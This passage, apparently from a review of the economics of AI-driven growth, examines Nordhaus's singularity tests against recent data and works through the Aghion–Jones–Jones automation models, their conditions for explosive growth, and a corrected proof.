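The tests can thus detect a singularity that builds gradually through existing forms of substitution, but if AI makes new kinds of substitution possible, past income shares contain little information about them. Some participants in the forum discussion similarly complained that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on a model with stronger assumptions about technological change than the alternatives. They were comparing his work with David Roodman's projection, which extends the long-run trend in world output without specifying what drives it. Roodman's approach avoids assumptions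 about σ, but decades of slow growth have interrupted the trend he extends, and population growth may no longer drive acceleration as it did in the past.

### Whether the statistics miss the growth

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, thought that productivity was already soaring and that official statistics failed to capture it. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a phone improves and its price stays the same, they should record a fall in price. If they miss the improvement, they overstate inflation and understate real output by the same amount.

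Nordhaus accepted that official statistics miss some improvements in quality. As of 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) made no explicit adjustment for the quality of cell phones. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 and took pictures about as good as those from a separate $100 to $200 camera. He used the roughly twentyfold increase in the number of photographs people took to estimate that cheap photography was worth an extra $25 billion a year to them, about a tenth of what Americans spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access.

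He doubted that such errors could hide a singularity, partly because businesses buy most information technology. In 2002, Americans bought information technology worth about 11% of GDP, and businesses made 77% of those purchases. If an airline uses better software to fill more seats with the same planes and crews, its measured productivity rises even if statisticians misjudge the software, because they still count the passengers.

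Consumers bought the remaining 23%, or about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that official figures understated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, which he thought was surely too high. The effect on the whole economy is then

0.025 × 10% = 0.25% a year

His working paper and its January 2017 revision both give 0.025%, but the correct figure is 0.25%. He wrote that a bias of 0.025% "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. The correct figure is harder to dismiss because it equals a quarter of measured total factor productivity growth between 2000 and 2014.

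The measurement bias still cannot explain the slowdown. American labor productivity grew by about 3.25% a year from 1995 to 2004, and then its annual growth rate fell by more than 1.75 percentage points. A constant bias lowers measured growth equally in both periods, so only an increase in the bias could account for the decline. Even a jump from zero to 0.25 points in 2004 would explain no more than a seventh of it.

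The amount of missing output leads to the same conclusion. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, American businesses would have produced about $3 trillion more in 2015. Consumers spent roughly $450 billion, or 2.5% of GDP, on information technology that year. To fill the gap, these products would have to provide unmeasured benefits worth more than six times what people paid.

Nordhaus also looked for traces of hidden progress outside the technology sector. If computers were improving much faster than statisticians realized, the industries using them would appear to produce more from the same inputs, so their measured productivity would grow faster. He compared 1987–2000 with 2000–2014 and found no general pattern. Productivity growth increased in only 14 of the 34 industries and sectors he listed. It rose sharply in data processing, but also in oil and gas extraction. In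 computer and electronics manufacturing, it fell from 11.0% to 4.5% a year.

This test works best for industries whose output is easy to count, such as steel and farming, and poorly for finance and health care, whose output officials have trouble measuring. If computers improved medical diagnosis without changing the number of appointments, neither the computers nor the better diagnoses would show up in productivity statistics.

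Leonard Nakamura (2020) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia came closer to Varian's view in *Evidence of Accelerating Mismeasurement of Growth and Inflation in the U.S.* Share prices, profits and investment in intangible assets had become unusually large relative to income, yet measured output was not growing fast enough to justify them. Nakamura argued that errors in measuring growth and prices had increased during the twenty-first century and might explain the apparent stagnation.

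A growing measurement error could explain a slowdown, so this argument avoids the main weakness of Varian's. But the evidence is indirect. Weaker competition or lower interest rates could also raise profits and share prices, without any hidden output. And even if mismeasurement were large enough to explain a slowdown of one or two percentage points, true growth would still be far below 20% a year.

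### Changes between 2015 and 2021

In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus moved the results on wages and capital-goods prices to an appendix. He replaced them with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which he scored as ambiguous, and productivity outside information technology, which he scored as negative. The supply side still had six tests, two of them positive, and the projected dates were still about a century away.

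Nordhaus stated his conclusion slightly more cautiously in the version published in 2021, whose opening pages the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces. He called the finding that the singularity is not near "tentative" and claimed that the tests "can give early warning signs of its occurrence". In 2017 he had hoped they would serve as "a running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating, accelerating or growing steadily.

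### The scoreboard since then

Nordhaus's data on productivity and capital's share ended in 2014 and 2015, years before generative AI became a commercial product. More recent American figures have barely changed the results of his tests.

The result of the productivity test has changed the most. According to BLS estimates from September 2025, output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 1.8% a year between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2025, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. The result has therefore arguably gone from negative to weakly positive. But the average since 1947 is 2.1%, and the years since 2019 include the pandemic, which distorted output and hours. Much of the period also came before businesses could buy generative AI.

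Capital's share has continued to rise. The BLS put labor's share of nonfarm business output at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Capital's share, again counted as everything other than pay, was therefore 46.2%. At 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2097, almost exactly the date Nordhaus calculated from data a decade older. At the 0.32 points a year he found for nonfarm business, it would get there in about 2131. The BLS has revised its figures since he wrote, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign of the accelerating rise his model predicts.

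AI can explain only a small part of the current rise in capital's share, which began around 2000, more than twenty years before firms adopted generative AI. A fall in labor's share over a few quarters could also reflect higher profit margins or output recovering before pay. To attribute the fall to AI, economists would need to show that labor's share fell most in the firms and industries that adopted AI most heavily.

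The wage test remains negative. Productivity has grown by 1.8% a year while labor's share has fallen, so hourly pay measured in units of output must have grown by less than 1.8% a year, compared with 2.6% in the 1990s. Capital as a whole has not become dramatically cheaper either. Equipment prices and especially construction costs rose sharply in 2021 and 2022.

AI has had its clearest effect on investment. In the first half of 2025, American spending on information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of GDP. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that growth in this spending accounted for 92% of GDP growth in those six months. He did not deduct imports, which supply much of the country's computing equipment, so the contribution to domestic production was smaller. His figure also measures demand for computers, which can raise GDP for a while even if the computers make nobody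 more productive.

Even a boom of this size would barely affect Nordhaus's test of information capital. If information equipment and software lose a quarter of their value each year, spending 4% of GDP a year on them sustains a stock worth 16% of GDP. Private capital is worth about two and a half times GDP, so this stock would make up about 6% of it, compared with 5.3% in 2012 by Nordhaus's figures. If spending doubled to 8% of GDP and stayed there, the share would still settle at only about 13%.

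The capital–output ratio is also slow to respond. Investing an additional 1% of GDP every year in assets with such short lives eventually adds 4% of GDP to the capital stock, which raises the ratio by less than 2%. The income that computers and software earn would be a better measure to track when updating Nordhaus's tests. It corresponds to the capital share in his equations, and it would respond much sooner if AI systems began to do a substantial part of the work that firms now pay people to do.

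## Aghion, Jones and Jones on automating production, 2017

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built their model around machines taking over work that only people could do before, which Nordhaus's model had left out. They presented it in Toronto in September 2017, at the National Bureau of Economic Research's first conference on the economics of AI. The organizers wanted to set a research agenda for economists, and the conference draft, labeled "Preliminary and Incomplete", was mostly a list of questions with a model for each. The finished chapter appeared in the conference volume in 2019.

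Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process that runs from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. Earlier machines mostly took over routine work, and AI might extend the process to driving, radiology or legal services. This approach let them use history to constrain the model, but it also limits what the model can predict, because history is a poor guide if AI differs in kind from earlier machines. Aghion kept to the parallel in *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024), which used past technological revolutions to estimate that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

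### Zeira's model and the new-task repair

The model began with *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, in which Zeira (1998) tried to explain why some countries stay so much poorer than others. A machine saves labor but costs capital, so firms buy it only where wages are high enough to justify the expense. Productive countries therefore automate first, which widens their lead.

Aghion and colleagues simplified Zeira's model. Production requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one. One worker produces one unit of a task until someone automates it, after which one unit of capital does. Combining the tasks gives the Cobb-Douglas function again, but the exponent α is now the share of tasks that machines perform, weighted by their importance. Because each task keeps a fixed share of spending, automating it permanently transfers that share of income from workers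 to the owners of capital.

Growth also rises as machines do more of the tasks. If technology improves by 1.2% a year, as in the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, output per worker grows by 1.8% a year when machines do one-third of the tasks, 2.4% when they do half and 3.6% when they do two-thirds. The United States automated much of its work in the twentieth century without any such acceleration and without a steady rise in capital's share. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, acknowledged two further problems with the 1998 model: labor's share eventually falls to zero, and increases in capital and labor account for all growth, leaving none to general technical progress.

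Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, proposed a solution in which researchers can either automate an old task or invent a new one that people do better. If they do both at the same pace, the automated fraction of tasks, the growth rate and income shares all stay constant. Prices keep automation and task creation in balance. A burst of automation makes it cheaper to produce with labor, which lowers the return on further automation and raises the return on inventing new tasks for people. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms end up automating everything.

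### A model in which every task is essential

Aghion, Jones and Jones repaired Zeira's model differently. They kept the list of tasks fixed and made the tasks complements, with σ below one. If β is the fraction of tasks that firms have automated, and firms spread capital evenly over those tasks and labor evenly over the rest, output is

Y = A·[β·(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)·(L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

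(The 2019 chapter prints the condition as ρ > 0, which Jones later marked as a misprint.) The ratio of capital's share of income to labor's share is then

(β/(1−β))^(1/σ) · (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Automation raises the first factor, because machines earn income from more tasks. Capital accumulation lowers the second, because as machines become plentiful, their products become cheaper and buyers spend a smaller share of their income on them. Aghion and colleagues call these opposing effects a race, which connects automation to Baumol's cost disease. Farming and manufacturing may have shrunk as shares of the economy because firms automated them.

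Suppose that σ is 0.5, A is 1, and an economy has 100 workers and 400 machines:

| | Tasks automated | Machines | Output | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 400 | 320 | 20% | 2.56 |
| Firms automate more tasks | 60% | 400 | 400 | 36% | 2.56 |
| People build more machines | 60% | 900 | 500 | 20% | 4.00 |

Automation raises output by a quarter, and the owners of machines receive the entire gain. When people then invest in more machines, capital's share returns to where it started, and wages end up 56% higher. Comparing only the first and last rows shows more automation, higher wages and a constant capital share, which is the pattern Kaldor described.

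The order in which automation and new machines arrive matters for workers. If the number of machines stays at 400, the wage is highest when machines do about 55% of the tasks, and further automation lowers it. Output keeps rising until machines do 80% of the tasks. At that point a machine earns as much as a worker, so firms have no reason to automate more until there are more machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones include this as a technical condition: automation raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labor.

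### Why automation acts like better workers

The production function can also be written as

Y = A·F(B·K, C·L), with B = (1/β)^(1/(1−σ)) and C = (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

where B and C measure how much each machine and each worker counts for. One might expect automation to make capital more effective, but when σ is below one, a higher β lowers B and raises C. In the example, moving from 50% to 60% automation makes each worker count for 56% more and each machine for 31% less. The 100 workers now have fewer tasks to cover, so each remaining task gets more labor, while firms must stretch the same 400 machines over more tasks. If tasks were substitutes, the effects would be reversed.

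Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that an economy can combine steady growth with constant income shares only if technical progress is equivalent to having more workers, except when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly one. Nordhaus instead assumed that progress augments only capital, and in his model growth in output per worker died out when σ was below one. In the task model, a stream of new machines can act like a growing workforce and keep output per worker rising even when σ is below one.

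### How much room a bottleneck leaves

The expression for C also shows how much automation can raise output while some tasks still need people. Suppose labor does every task at first, then firms automate a fraction β of them, and those tasks become free and unlimited. Output cannot exceed C times its old level. With σ at 0.5, C is 1/(1−β)², so the limit is 4 times when half the tasks are automated and 100 times when 90% are.

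Two effects produce the fourfold rise at half automated. All the workers move to the remaining half of the tasks, which doubles the output of each. The free tasks also replace some of the rest, since σ is low but not zero, and this doubles total output again. How much the second effect adds depends heavily on σ:

| σ between tasks | Output limit, half automated | Output limit, 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
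| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 100,000 times |

With σ at zero and half the tasks automated, the limit is the same doubling as in Baumol's example.

A bottleneck therefore rules out infinite output but can still allow an enormous rise. At 2% a year, an economy needs more than 230 years to grow a hundredfold. If it did so in 20 years, growth would average 26% a year, well above Nordhaus's 20% threshold. At the limit, workers would receive nearly all the income, because the automated tasks would cost nothing.

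These figures are upper limits for an economy that starts with no automation, a point modern economies passed long ago. In the earlier example, where machines already do half the tasks, making those machines free and unlimited would raise output only from 320 to 400. Large gains come from automating tasks that people still do. The remaining gain therefore depends on the fraction of tasks machines do today, which nobody has measured well. In later lecture slides, Aghion and colleagues called this an "interesting question" and gave no figure.

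### Almost complete automation with steady growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones ran three simulations that differ mainly in how β changes over time. In the first, firms start with no tasks automated and automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Machines eventually do almost all tasks, yet C rises by 2% a year, growth stabilizes, and capital's share of income levels off at about one-third.

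With σ at 0.5, firms need to automate only 1% of the remaining tasks each year to produce that 2%. After 500 years, people would do 0.7% of all tasks and still earn two-thirds of national income, because automated tasks would be so cheap that most spending would go to the few that still needed people. The model assumes that every worker can do any of the tasks that remain as their number shrinks, which may not hold for specialists such as radiologists.

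The result also requires automation to be slow enough. In a footnote, the authors credit Pascual Restrepo with showing that if firms automate too large a fraction each year relative to the investment rate, capital's share goes to 100% and the economy becomes an AK economy. The threshold is easy to find when σ is 0.5. Suppose that people save 21% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and A is again 1:

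| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth | Long-run capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 3% | 6% | 52% |
| 5% | 10% | 71% |
| 8% or more | 16% | 100% |

Automating at 1% a year makes workers more effective by 2% a year, and capital accumulation easily keeps up. If automation exceeds 8% a year, effective labor grows faster than people can build machines. Machines become the scarce input, so their owners receive all the income in the limit, and growth cannot exceed 16% a year because saving cannot expand the capital stock any faster. Capital's familiar one-third share of income therefore depends on slow automation as well as complementary tasks.

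A more serious restriction is that automation has to be the only kind of technical progress, so machines take over new tasks but never get better at old ones. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this too extreme, since farmers went from the plow to the tractor, then to the combine harvester and GPS. They suggest that better machines could raise the effectiveness of capital exactly as fast as automation dilutes it, which would keep growth balanced. They admit that this looks like a coincidence, though they cite a model by Gene Grossman and co-authors in which something similar is the best outcome for the economy. But the dilution runs out as automation nears completion. With σ at 0.5, B falls from 4 when half of tasks are automated to 1 when all are, so after the halfway point machines could become only four times as effective before growth stopped being balanced.

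### Constant shares with accelerating growth

In the second simulation, general technology also improves by 2% a year, and the authors choose the path of β that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years. This requires β to grow at (1−β)(1−σ) times the growth rate of capital per worker, a condition the authors call a knife-edge. If β and σ are both 0.5 and capital per worker grows by 4% a year, firms must automate another 0.5% of all tasks each year.

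One might expect constant shares to go with constant growth, but growth accelerates. Output grows at

g_Y = g_A + β·g_K

where g_A and g_K are the growth rates of technology and capital. If capital and output grew at the same rate, that rate would be g_A/(1−β), or 3% when β is one-third and 5% when β is 0.6. As β rises, so does growth. It is Zeira's result again, except that capital's share of income no longer rises with it. When the authors stop automation after year 150, nothing opposes the falling price of automated goods. Capital's share shrinks and growth sinks back toward 2%.

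This simulation undermines Nordhaus's most useful test, which is based on capital's share of income. In the simulation, growth more than doubles relative to the underlying rate of technical progress while that share stays flat. The result also complicates his evidence on the elasticity of substitution. An economist who did not know β would see capital per worker rising with no change in income shares and conclude that σ was exactly one, although it is below one at every moment. Estimates near one, such as Nordhaus's for American business, are therefore compatible with tasks that are strong complements.

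### Alternating periods of automation

The authors designed the third simulation to be closer to recent American history, in which capital's share had risen and growth was slow. The economy alternates between thirty years of automation and thirty years without any, and general technology improves by 0.4% a year throughout. During automation, growth is fast and capital's share rises. When automation stops, growth falls at once, but capital's share falls only as machines accumulate. An economy that has recently stopped automating therefore has a high capital share and slow growth, as the authors thought the United States did.

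They describe the resemblance as superficial and add that other parameter values produce a wide range of outcomes, including a higher future capital share instead of a lower one. The exercise shows that slow growth and a high capital share are consistent with the model. It is not evidence that American firms stopped automating, because the authors chose the thirty-year periods to get the pattern they wanted.

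### Evidence from industries and robots

If automation raises capital's share of income within an industry, the rise should be visible in industry data. Aghion, Jones and Jones examined American industries and found that capital's share had risen since about 2000 in agriculture, construction, chemicals, computer manufacturing, motor vehicles, publishing, telecommunications and retail, among others. In education, health and government, it had been stable or had risen slightly since 1990, after a large fall between 1950 and 1980 that they could not explain.

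Motor vehicles should provide the clearest case, because carmakers bought more than 56% of all new industrial robots in 2014. Computers and electronics came next with under 12%. Although they had access to the same robots, countries differed in how capital's share in transportation equipment changed. It rose considerably in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but has fallen in Italy and the United Kingdom since 1995. In 2014 it ranged from about 20% in the United Kingdom to more than 50% in the United States, partly because the American data cover only motor vehicles while the European data include aircraft and ships.

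Aghion, Jones and Jones found little correlation across industries between the increase in robots from 2004 to 2014 and the change in capital's share. They cite a more formal study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, covering 1993 to 2007, which also found no systematic relationship between robots and income shares, although adopting robots was associated with higher labor productivity. Robots were still a small part of all capital, and other forces were also changing income shares, including weaker unions, higher markups and the growth of very large firms that spend little of their revenue on wages.

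The missing correlation is only weak evidence against the model. Automation raises capital's share at first, but the investment that follows lowers it, so an industry can automate heavily and end up with the same capital share it started with, as in the example with 900 machines. For the same reason, a strong correlation would have given the model little support. To test the model properly, economists would need to measure β directly and separate its effect from that of capital accumulation.

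### What the model takes as given

The model does not explain the pace of automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones choose a path for β and work out what follows, so each simulation depends on that choice. They considered making β the result of research effort, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done, but found that automation could then outpace the falling price of automated goods or lag behind it, depending on details about which they "do not have strong priors", as they wrote in the 2017 working paper. They therefore showed that the Kaldor facts are compatible with continual automation, but not why an economy would automate at a rate that produces them.

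The assumption of a fixed list of tasks also matters. When tasks are complements, each additional task is another that the economy cannot do without. In the production function that Nakamura and Zeira use, doubling the number of tasks with σ at 0.5 would cut output by three-quarters, because the same workers would have to cover twice as many essential jobs. No firm would adopt new tasks that reduced output, so Nakamura and Zeira require σ to be above one, whereas Aghion, Jones and Jones assume it is below one. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid the problem by having each new task replace an old one. Whether new work for people eases a bottleneck or creates another therefore depends on how the model treats the tasks that the new work replaces.

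The model also requires that people remain at least as good as machines at some tasks. The economist Patrick Francois, who discussed the paper at the conference, accepted its logic but doubted that this condition would hold forever. He found the scientists there persuasive. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (2019), he wrote that few of them doubted that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, though they disagreed about when.

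Francois thought that even then people would still have the work of checking what machines were doing and revising their goals, because people's values and knowledge change. He gave the example of machines told in 2035 to maximize human welfare that still give no weight to animals in 2050, although people have come to care about them by then. Machines could help with the analysis, but people would have to decide what they wanted, and in a democracy that would take up a great many people's time.

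This work might not support wages the way the model's remaining tasks do. Labor keeps its two-thirds share in the first simulation because production stops without it, so buyers have to pay whatever it costs. Factories could keep running while citizens argued about their goals, unless the law required human approval first. With such a law, people would be choosing to let the speed of human decisions limit production.

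## Aghion, Jones and Jones on automating research and the conditions for explosive growth

Machines can also take over the work of producing new technology. Aghion and colleagues pointed out that researchers had already automated much of what they do, from typing papers and ordering supplies to analyzing data and sequencing genomes. They therefore put their task model into Jones's idea production function:

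dA/dt = A^φ·F(B·K, C·S)

S is the number of researchers, K is the stock of machines and φ is the research feedback. F is the function from their model of goods production, but β is now the fraction of research tasks that machines do. B and C again measure how much each machine and each researcher counts for. A simplifying assumption is that people make all the goods, so Y = A·L.

### A one-time rise in automation

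Suppose laboratories automate some additional research tasks and then stop. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is below one, researchers become the scarce input as machines accumulate, and the equation approaches

dA/dt = A^φ·C·S

With σ at 0.5, moving from 50% to 60% automation raises C by 56%, just as it did in goods production. Technology improves faster at first, but if φ is below one, growth eventually returns to its old long-run rate. The level of technology stays higher, which economists call a level effect. With φ at 0.5, it ends up about 2.4 times what it would otherwise have been. Growth rises permanently only if φ equals one, as in Romer's equation.

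If σ is exactly one, the same change raises growth permanently. When the population and the number of researchers both grow at the rate n, technology grows at n/(1 − φ − β). With n at 1% and φ at zero, technology grows 1% a year without automation, 2% when machines do half of the research tasks and 4% when they do three-quarters. The number of machines grows with the economy, so research speeds up when machines do more of it.

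If σ is above one, laboratories can do without researchers. Under fairly general conditions, capital accumulation is then enough to make growth explode, even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues gave this as one reason to concentrate on values below one. They had no measurement of σ for research, so this reason rests on the consequence being implausible.

### Continuous automation with a fixed number of researchers

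If laboratories automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, C grows at a steady rate, g_C, and technology grows in the long run at

g = (g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ)

where g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers. In Jones's 1995 model, long-run growth stopped if g_S fell to zero. Here automation can replace population growth.

Suppose 1,000 researchers are spread evenly over 100 tasks, ten to a task, and laboratories automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year. After 69 years, 50 tasks are left, with 20 researchers each. After 229 years, ten tasks are left, with 100 researchers each. If σ is 0.5, this reallocation makes researchers 2% more effective each year. If φ is also 0.5, technology grows by 4% a year with no additional researchers.

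The result holds only if machines remain plentiful, so capital has to grow faster than C. With a constant population, output and capital grow in the long run as fast as technology does, which in the example is 4%, compared with 2% for C. If φ were negative, technology and capital would grow more slowly than C. Machines would then become the scarce input in research, and growth would gradually die away. According to a footnote in the chapter, a positive φ is sufficient, but much of the evidence discussed below suggests that φ is negative.

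The pace of automation is again an assumption. In later lecture slides, Aghion and colleagues conceded that automation in this model proceeds at "just the right rate" and asked whether population growth might be needed to drive it. Philip Trammell took up the same point when the Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, asked him and the economist Seth Benzell to evaluate the chapter. Progress in automating research presumably comes from technological progress, and Trammell noted that when a model includes this link, growth is explosive for some parameter values. The chapter leaves out this case.

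### Two types of explosion

Aghion and colleagues introduced the labels Type I and Type II for growth that accelerates without end. If the growth rate doubles every decade, output is still finite at every date, so the explosion is Type I. If output instead takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on, it will have doubled infinitely many times by year 20, so the explosion is Type II.

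Futurists had used "singularity" for both types of explosion. Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil's date of 2045 as the start of a Type I. Benzell called the distinction the best taxonomy of economic singularities he had seen. Some objected that infinite output is physically impossible. Trammell replied that exponential growth presumably can't continue forever either, yet economists routinely assume it does. The labels describe how strongly growth accelerates while the equations still apply.

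### Full automation of goods production

In the first of the chapter's four examples, machines do every task in producing goods, while technology keeps improving at a constant rate. This is the AK model with a rising A, which Nordhaus's economy approached when σ was above one. So growth again equals g_A + s·A − δ, and the explosion is Type I.

Trammell pointed out that growth can explode even if A doesn't grow exponentially. With a fixed number of human researchers and φ below one, the growth rate of technology falls over time, but its level still rises without limit, and so does the growth rate of output. Such an explosion can be slow. If A starts at 0.4 in the earlier AK economy, with a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%, and research adds 0.004 to A every year, output grows by 6% a year at first, 15.5% after a century and about 25% after two centuries.

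### Full automation of research

In the second example, machines do all the research and people still make the goods:

dA/dt = K·A^φ

Better technology raises output, people invest part of the output in more machines, and the machines improve technology. To show where this leads, Aghion and colleagues replaced K with A, which gives a single equation that anyone can solve by hand:

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

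Dividing both sides by A^(1+φ) and integrating from a starting value A₀ gives

A(t)^(−φ) = A₀^(−φ) − φ·t

If φ is positive, the right-hand side reaches zero at t* = 1/(φ·A₀^φ), and A is then infinite. The initial growth rate is A₀^φ, so t* is 1 divided by the product of φ and the initial growth rate. If φ is 0.5 and technology starts out growing at 2% a year, t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years.

| Year | Growth rate of technology | Technology relative to the start |
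|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 |
| 100 | Infinite | Infinite |

For the first half of the period, growth stays within the range that fast-growing countries have achieved. It reaches 20% only ten years before the end.

The full model, with separate equations for technology and capital, also gives a Type II explosion whenever φ is positive, but a slower one, because people have to build the machines. With φ again at 0.5 and no depreciation, an economy whose technology initially grows at 2% a year and whose capital initially grows at 1.5% reaches infinite output after 200 years instead of 100.

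The exponent on A differs between the two versions. In dA/dt = K·A^φ, the exponent φ is the research feedback, which describes how existing knowledge affects what a given stock of machines can discover. In the single equation, the exponent is 1 + φ, and the added 1 represents the additional machines that better technology lets people build. When the number of researchers is fixed, a singularity requires a research feedback above one. When the researchers are machines that people can keep building, any feedback above zero is enough, even though each percentage point of progress still gets harder. Someone who mistook the single equation for an ordinary idea production function would wrongly conclude that the feedback must be above one in this case too.

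### Partial automation when σ equals one

The third example has people working in both goods production and research, with an elasticity of exactly one between tasks:

Y = A^η·K^α·L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^β·S^λ·A^φ

Here α is the automated share of goods tasks, β is the automated share of research tasks, and η measures how strongly technology raises output. The numbers of workers and researchers are constant. Growth explodes, with infinite output at a finite date, if

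ηβ/((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1

In the long run, a 1% improvement in technology lets the economy sustain η/(1 − α)% more capital, and 1% more capital supports technology that is β/(1 − φ)% better. Multiplying the two gives the return on one pass through this feedback loop, much like k in Yudkowsky's account of the Chicago reactor. If α, β and φ are all one-half, the product is 2η, so growth explodes if η is above one-half.

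With η at one, the condition becomes β > (1 − α)(1 − φ). The table gives the share of research tasks that laboratories must automate:

| Goods tasks automated | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | More than 33% | More than 67% | No share is enough |
| Half | More than 25% | More than 50% | No share is enough |
| Two-thirds | More than 17% | More than 33% | No share is enough |
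| 90% | More than 5% | More than 10% | More than 30% |

Some of these thresholds are so low that they raise the question of why growth has not already exploded. They follow from setting σ to one, as Hanson did in his variation with jobs reserved for people. If σ is even slightly below one, the remaining human tasks eventually constrain growth, and an explosion requires machines to do all of them. Aghion and colleagues considered values below one the natural case for research, so the third example departs from their preferred assumption.

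### The error in the proof

The published proof of this condition was wrong, although the condition itself is correct. Aghion and colleagues multiplied the growth rate of technology by that of capital and simplified the result through a chain of inequalities. They concluded in the last line that the square of technology's growth rate exceeds A^(P−1), where P is the product in the explosion condition. If P is above one, this inequality implies that growth accelerates fast enough to produce a singularity.

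Multiplying out the preceding line of the proof gives a different exponent, η + α + β + φ − 3. When η is 1 and α, β and φ are each 1/2, this exponent is −0.5, but the printed proof has +1. The corrected inequality shows only that growth exceeds a number that shrinks as technology advances, which doesn't prove that growth explodes. The December 2017 version by Aghion and colleagues already contained the same faulty proof.

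Trammell found the error while writing his evaluation. A note on Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter reads "This last step is wrong" and thanks Trammell for providing a correct proof. Another note links to an "elegant proof" by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

When P is above one and capital does not depreciate, the equations have a solution in which technology and capital both become infinite on a fixed date. For the values above, technology grows at 4/τ and capital at 6/τ, where τ is the number of years remaining. Those rates are 2% and 3% with 200 years to go, and 20% and 30% with 20 years to go. An economy that starts with more technology and more capital than this path can never fall behind it, because more of either speeds up the growth of the other. Choosing a later date makes the path's starting point as low as necessary, so every economy starts above some such path and must reach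 infinite output at a finite date.

### Full automation of goods and research

Trammell drew a stronger conclusion from the third example. As α approaches one, 1 − α approaches zero and P grows without bound, whatever the value of φ. Machines that can do every task in both goods production and research therefore always produce a Type II explosion, however quickly ideas get harder to find. "This could have been the paper's headline result," he wrote, but the chapter never quite states it. Aghion, Jones and Jones replied in February 2023 that they agreed with all of the evaluators' points.

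The result no longer depends on σ, because no human tasks are left to become scarce. A low φ only delays the explosion. If η is one, φ is −2, and nothing depreciates, capital grows four times as fast as technology in the long run. If capital initially grows at 10% a year and technology at 2.5%, output becomes infinite after 40 years. If φ is 0.5 instead and capital initially grows at the same rate, it takes 15 years.

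### Superintelligence and physical technology

The fourth example follows the futurists more closely, with an AI that improves itself first and transforms the economy afterwards. Aghion and colleagues divided tasks into cognitive and physical ones. The AI's productivity at cognitive tasks follows

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^(1+ω)

which is the equation already solved, with ω in place of φ. If ω is positive, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

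Unlimited intelligence does not directly produce unlimited output if physical tasks are essential, and the authors thought it uncontroversial that they are. The superintelligence would have to improve physical technology as well:

dA_phys/dt = A_cog^ψ·F(K, L)

With capital and labor fixed, physical technology becomes infinite only if ψ is at least as large as ω, so the chapter's claim that any positive ψ makes it explode too is too strong. If ω is 1 and ψ is 0.5, then by the date intelligence becomes infinite, physical technology has advanced only twice as far as it would have if the AI had never improved. The more abruptly intelligence explodes, the less time physical research has to benefit from it. Aghion, Jones and Jones themselves noted that the link could also fail because physical productivity may have a maximum that no amount of intelligence can raise.

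### Tasks that resist automation

The chapter follows its examples with a list of objections, all of which concern bottlenecks of some kind. Trammell thought that putting the objections last played down the chapter's most radical results. Some of the objections rule out much more than others.

The simplest is that AI may never be able to do every essential task. As in goods production, when σ is below one, a single task that only humans can do prevents infinite growth, but it doesn't prevent a very large burst of progress. Suppose people do all research tasks until free, unlimited machines take over 90% of them. With σ at 0.5, effective research effort rises a hundredfold. If φ is −2 and technology had been growing by 1% a year, its growth rate jumps to 100%. Technology then doubles in a little over two years and triples in less than nine, by which time its growth rate has fallen below 4%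 a year.

That is an upper limit, as it was for goods. Gradual automation has a much milder effect. In a later model calibrated to historical data, Jones and Tonetti found that automating both goods and ideas accelerates growth, but weak links make the acceleration remarkably slow.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Even fully automated research might run into a shortage of discoveries. Aghion and colleagues distinguished two reasons why φ could be low. One is the burden of knowledge, in which scientists have to learn ever more before they can contribute anything new. AI might overcome this because it could absorb far more existing knowledge than a person can. The other is fishing out, in which people make the easy discoveries first. AI might be better at finding the discoveries that remain, they wrote, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

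Charles Jones also co-wrote the main study of the question, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It measured research productivity as the growth rate per researcher and found sharp declines in nearly every area it examined. Doubling the density of computer chips on the schedule of Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a passage quoted by the education website EdCentral, the study concluded that research effort across the American economy must double every 13 years to keep growth in GDP per person constant. A blog post, *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*, gives the study's count of researchers as 23 times the 1930 level, with no increase in growth. Among listed firms, research productivity fell by about 10% a year on average, according to *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford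 press release on the working paper.
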